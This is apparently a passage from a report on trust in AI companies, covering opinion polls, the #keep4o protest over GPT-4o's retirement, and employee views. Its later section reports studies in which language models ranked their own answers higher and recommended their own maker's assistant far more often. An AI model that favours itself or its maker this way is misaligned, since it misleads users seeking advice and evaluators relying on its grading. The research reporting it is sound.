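| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | −1.5 |

If 73% of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, loyalty to the company can't be common among the public, though it could be strong among its customers. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, 47% had heard of Anthropic and 74% had heard of OpenAI, while at least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta.

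People may trust a product more than the company behind it. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was +18, twice OpenAI's. More people know the product's name, which probably explains some of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because even if everyone had an opinion of ChatGPT, and opinions split as they do for OpenAI, its net trust would be only about +16.

Google's lead may come partly from trust in its older products. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,566 registered voters in which 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Only 10% named it for developing AI responsibly, but that still put it first among eight companies, because 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Laughlin reports that Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, ahead of Panasonic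 and Toyota, and suggests that this helps Gemini there. So a foreign company can earn more trust than famous domestic ones. But a good record in search is weak evidence that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

Morning Consult found more trust than distrust in OpenAI, while voters in the Veleonis poll viewed the company negatively by a margin of at least 20 points. The two results aren't directly comparable because the questions were different and 60% of the Veleonis sample rarely or never used AI.

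People who use AI tend to have a better opinion of AI companies than people who don't. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 41% of daily AI users in Britain had a favourable opinion of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one. Unfavourable opinions were much more common among former users (69%) and people who had never used AI (76%). Good experiences with AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products. The poll covered AI companies in general, so it can't show whether users favour their own provider over its rivals.

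People do not necessarily trust their favourite product the most. YouGov (2026) found that 33.7% of recent American users of generative AI liked or preferred ChatGPT most, compared with 18.2% for Gemini. Some of them may never have tried another assistant, so their preference is weak evidence of how they would judge the two side by side.

Political identity seems to affect trust in AI companies too. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. ChatGPT's accuracy is unlikely to explain this, since supporters of both parties can use the same product. The parties' views of AI in general don't fully explain it either, since the gap for Anthropic was only one point (The Washington Times, 2026). People may be judging which political side a company is on, which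 resembles ingroup bias even though they don't belong to the company.

### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed most users' access to the old one. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protesters were clearly attached to something, which could have been the company, the model or a familiar way of talking.

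*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could have two reasons. A language model classified the posts. The first category combines trust with emotional attachment, so the 37% doesn't measure trust alone.

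Loyalty to OpenAI is the least convincing explanation for the protests. Loyal customers should have given GPT-5 the benefit of the doubt because the same company made it, but many protesters called it cold or less capable and accused OpenAI of betraying them. The trust they had built up in the earlier model did not carry over to GPT-5.

However, few of them talked about leaving. Lai found few accounts of people moving to another company's assistant, and only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that dissatisfied customers can either leave or complain, and that loyalty affects which they do, so the complaints could be a sign of loyalty to OpenAI. But people also complain when leaving is difficult, and someone who believes their companion exists only in GPT-4o can't get it from Google. Those who quietly switched to Gemini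 also had little reason to post under #keep4o.

Attachment to the model is harder to separate from attachment to its manner. One user in Lai's study said their companion, Rui, would not be himself without GPT-4o, which suggests attachment to that particular model. Others missed its warmth, which another model might imitate. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on several generations of GPT models, suggests that the protest can be understood as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. This fits many of the posts, but not those from people whose work had suffered. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, one user mourned the old model as a friend, while another complained that the new version reasoned badly.

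Researchers could test these explanations by giving former GPT-4o users several weeks with a newer model that writes in the same style, without telling them which model it is. If the users were satisfied, they had been attached to the style. If they were satisfied only until they learned the model's name, the name mattered. The results would still apply only to people with a strong attachment. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post.

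### Employees and their employer's models

There is even less evidence about employees, and public statements measure trust poorly. Wu mentions an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who in November 2025 called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. So employees don't always defend their company's models. But this was one person's view of an old model, and they may still have trusted OpenAI's newer models more than any rival's.

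In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories had to prove where they worked, as Wu notes, so the letter is good evidence that insiders are willing to criticise their industry. It does not measure whether they trust their own company more than others, because an employee could think the whole industry is moving too fast and still believe that their own company is the most careful.

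To measure loyalty among staff, researchers would have to ask employees of at least two companies to rate both companies' models on the same tasks. If OpenAI's staff thought OpenAI's model was more accurate and Anthropic's staff thought Anthropic's was, at least one group would be wrong. The researchers could then hide the models' names and see whether the disagreement disappeared, although some employees would probably recognise their own company's model by its style.

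Employees might also have good reasons to see their own company's models differently from outsiders. They may know about safety work that outsiders can't see, which would justify more trust. They may also have seen embarrassing failures before release, while knowing a rival's model only as a finished product. People often choose an employer because they already believe in its approach, so a gap in trust may predate the job.

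If a company uses its own models to grade answers, its employees may see test results that are too flattering because the models themselves are biased. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions. With the names hidden, each model placed its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Showing the names slightly weakened this preference, so shared style is a more likely cause than the name. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the result shows that the models disagreed but not which rankings were right. In other experiments, names mattered more. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false company labels could greatly change the scores that models gave to the same texts. Lehr,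 Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models linked their own names with positive words, and that this preference usually followed whichever identity the researchers assigned to them. Customers can encounter the same bias when they ask for a recommendation. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about which AI assistant to use, while other companies' models named it in 15%.

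### After the security incidents of 2026

Several security incidents later in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The available polls can't show whether these changed trust in the companies, because that would require asking the same question about each company before and after the incidents. Morning Consult's figures end in April. The Veleonis results, published in August, come from interviews in early May, before the incidents.

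Polls taken after the incidents mostly concern AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in mid-September, Americans tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The incidents may have contributed to these worries, but neither result shows that people lost trust in a particular company.

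An August survey, reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), found that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Voters in the Veleonis poll in May had viewed Amodei less negatively than the other two. The polls asked different questions and reached different age groups, so they don't show that Amodei's reputation had suffered most. People who distrust a chief executive may also still trust the company's models.

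Even with a matching pair of polls, a drop in trust would not by itself show that the incidents caused it, because trust was already falling. Morning Consult's average net trust for ten AI brands dropped from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 5.5 by September without any incidents. Researchers would have to check whether trust fell faster than before, and whether it fell further for the companies involved than for others.

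Net trust in a company can also fall without its customers becoming less loyal. If one in ten Americans formed their first opinion of Anthropic because of an incident, and that opinion was distrust, the company's net trust would fall from +8 to −2 even if everyone who already trusted it still did. A better study would follow the same people over time and compare Anthropic's customers with everyone else. If customers lost less trust than other people after learning the same facts, they might be making excuses for the company, or they might have good experiences to weigh against the incident.

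Rising use of ChatGPT after July 2026 doesn't show that trust in OpenAI was unchanged, because use can rise while trust falls. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and that use kept rising after trust began to fall in late 2025.
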